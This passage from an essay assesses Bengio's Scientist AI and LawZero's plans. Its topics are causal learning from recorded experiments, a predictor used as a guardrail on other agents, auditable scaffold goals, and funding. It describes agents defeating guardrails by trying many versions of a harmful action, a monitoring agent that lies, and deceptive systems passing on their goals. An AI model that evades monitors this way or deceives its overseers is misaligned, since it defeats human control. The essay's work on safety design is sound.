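*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system that can't explore will always lag behind those that can, and may never understand causes. If gardening records show that fertilised plants grow taller, the fertiliser may work, or gardeners may be fertilising their sunniest beds. Both explanations predict the same records. A gardener could settle the question by tossing a coin to decide which rows to fertilise. According to the post, a system that never acts probably can't do without such experiments.

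The objection is correct about records of that kind, but the system could also read the notes of a gardener who had already tossed the coin. Scientists have run many such randomized experiments, and Bengio and colleagues include them in the Predictor's data. They also build its beliefs from causal models and let it answer questions about interventions, so it does not have to treat every regularity as a cause. One reader of the post added that causes generally come before their effects, and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The author replied that a system relying on this would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

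A system that combined the results of thousands of experiments could draw conclusions that nobody had drawn before. But if nobody has run the experiment that would settle a question, the Predictor can only report that it is uncertain. People, or the code around it, would have to run the experiment and add the result to the data for a later version, so the Predictor would learn more slowly than an agent with its own laboratory.

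Bengio told Wiblin that his design might reason better than current models, because a model that recovers the causes behind its data should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this, since the leading companies would presumably invest in a method that made their models more capable. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too busy competing to consider anything beyond small changes to their current methods. Both replies are plausible, but neither is evidence that the method works.

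LawZero plans to train small models from scratch with the Scientist AI objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. A clear loss of ability would support the critics. A good result would be encouraging, although a method can work in a small model and fail in a large one.

### A check on other companies' agents

Bengio's main reply to the demand for agents is that agents need a reliable check, which does not have to be an agent itself. In his 2025 talk, he pointed out that judging whether a proposed action could hurt people only requires a prediction. He considers the AI monitors that companies already use too weak to hold back very powerful agents, and one of those agents might lie if it were used as the monitor.

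Using such a system to check agents also weakens the competitive argument, because the check can be sold to the companies that make the agents. Even *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is positive about LawZero's short-term plan, which it describes as training a language model to anticipate what could go wrong with a user's request.

An agent trying to get past a guardrail can search for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves 1 in 100 versions of a harmful action, an agent that tries 100 versions has about a 63% chance of getting one approved. According to Wiblin's summary, Bengio proposes using the same model as both agent and guardrail and asking it different kinds of question, so that neither has learned to defeat the other. But LawZero's first planned use would lack that protection, because the guardrail would check other companies' agents, which are trained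 separately.

The guardrail can at least consider the agent's earlier attempts, because Bengio and colleagues allow its estimate of harm to depend on past questions. Forty rejected versions of the same action are good evidence that something is wrong. An operator could also stop an agent after a few refusals.

Blocking an action is not always safe. An agent steering a ship through a narrow channel, for example, can't just do nothing. Bengio and colleagues say that a guarded agent needs a cautious default for when its proposed action looks too risky, such as slowing down and calling the captain. Someone has to design that default for each kind of work.

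Research is the other use LawZero emphasises, with the Scientist AI proposing hypotheses in fields such as medicine, climate science and cybersecurity. Research suits a system that does not act, because scientists normally test a hypothesis before relying on it. Bengio is most concerned about research on AI itself. He told Wiblin that using an untrusted AI to design the next generation is the most dangerous bet companies are on course to make, because a deceptive system could pass on its goals. A goal-free system would have no goals to pass on, although its designs could still contain mistakes.

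### Goals in code that people can read

If people build agents anyway, LawZero would put the agents' goals in the Scaffold, where people can audit them. Bengio and colleagues also specify that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan forward by itself. Any long-term plan has to be in the Scaffold's records, where people can look for it.

In the bridge example, an auditor could find the line that counts only "yes" votes and object before the program did anything. Nobody can do that with a goal that a network learned during training. The goal is also easier to change, because an engineer can edit the line without retraining the network. But an auditor can't tell from the goal alone which plan the search will find. "Win the vote" looks harmless, and the rumour comes from the list of actions and the predictor's estimates, so an auditor would have to check those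 as well as the goal.

LawZero is now working on agents of this kind. Bengio told Wiblin that people wrongly thought the Scientist AI was incompatible with agency, partly because of how he had presented it. He said the mathematics behind the Predictor could be reused, with modified training, to give an agent the same kind of guarantee. The paper that followed in July does not extend the guarantee to such agents, and it leaves for future work the rules that their Scaffolds would need. Until LawZero publishes that work, the case for these agents depends on a visible goal and a good predictor, and a search can exploit the predictor's mistakes even when the goal is sound.

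### Money and time

Bengio founded LawZero as a nonprofit in June 2025, with early support from Mila, the Quebec AI institute. BetaKit reports that LawZero chose this structure to protect itself from market and government pressure. By the time of the interview with Wiblin, it had raised about $35 million from philanthropy. LawZero lists the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute, the chip maker NVIDIA and Jaan Tallinn among its backers.

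In September 2026, Canada promised 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros, worth slightly more, for a joint project with LawZero, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* ("A joint project by Canada and Germany, with help from one of the godfathers of AI"). Two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, will supply the computing. Ministers in both countries said the project would strengthen their technological independence, so LawZero may face political expectations even though it has no shareholders.

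LawZero plans to demonstrate a guardrail in 2027 that would check agents such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to Be Giant. This would be hard if, as Bengio said in remarks reported by TRT World, a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. By Wiblin's summary, a Scientist AI as large as the leading models would cost billions, which is far more than LawZero has. A smaller guardrail might still catch crude attacks, but it would be least reliable against the most capable agents, which worry Bengio most.

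Critics therefore fear that the Scientist AI will arrive too late. Bengio replied to Wiblin that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, that he sees no better path, and that it would be foolish to bet everything on patching current systems, which may learn to evade the patches. This is a good argument for funding the research, because trying several approaches is safer than relying on one when nobody knows which will work, but it gives no reason to expect the system to be ready in time.

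Governments could change the timetable. Bengio thinks middle powers such as Canada, Britain and Australia might catch up with the leading laboratories by specialising in safety. He also wants research into how rival countries could verify each other's promises. One reader of the interview thought the Scientist AI would be more promising if a worldwide ban on superintelligence came first, because developers could then build the Scientist AI carefully without having to beat a faster rival.
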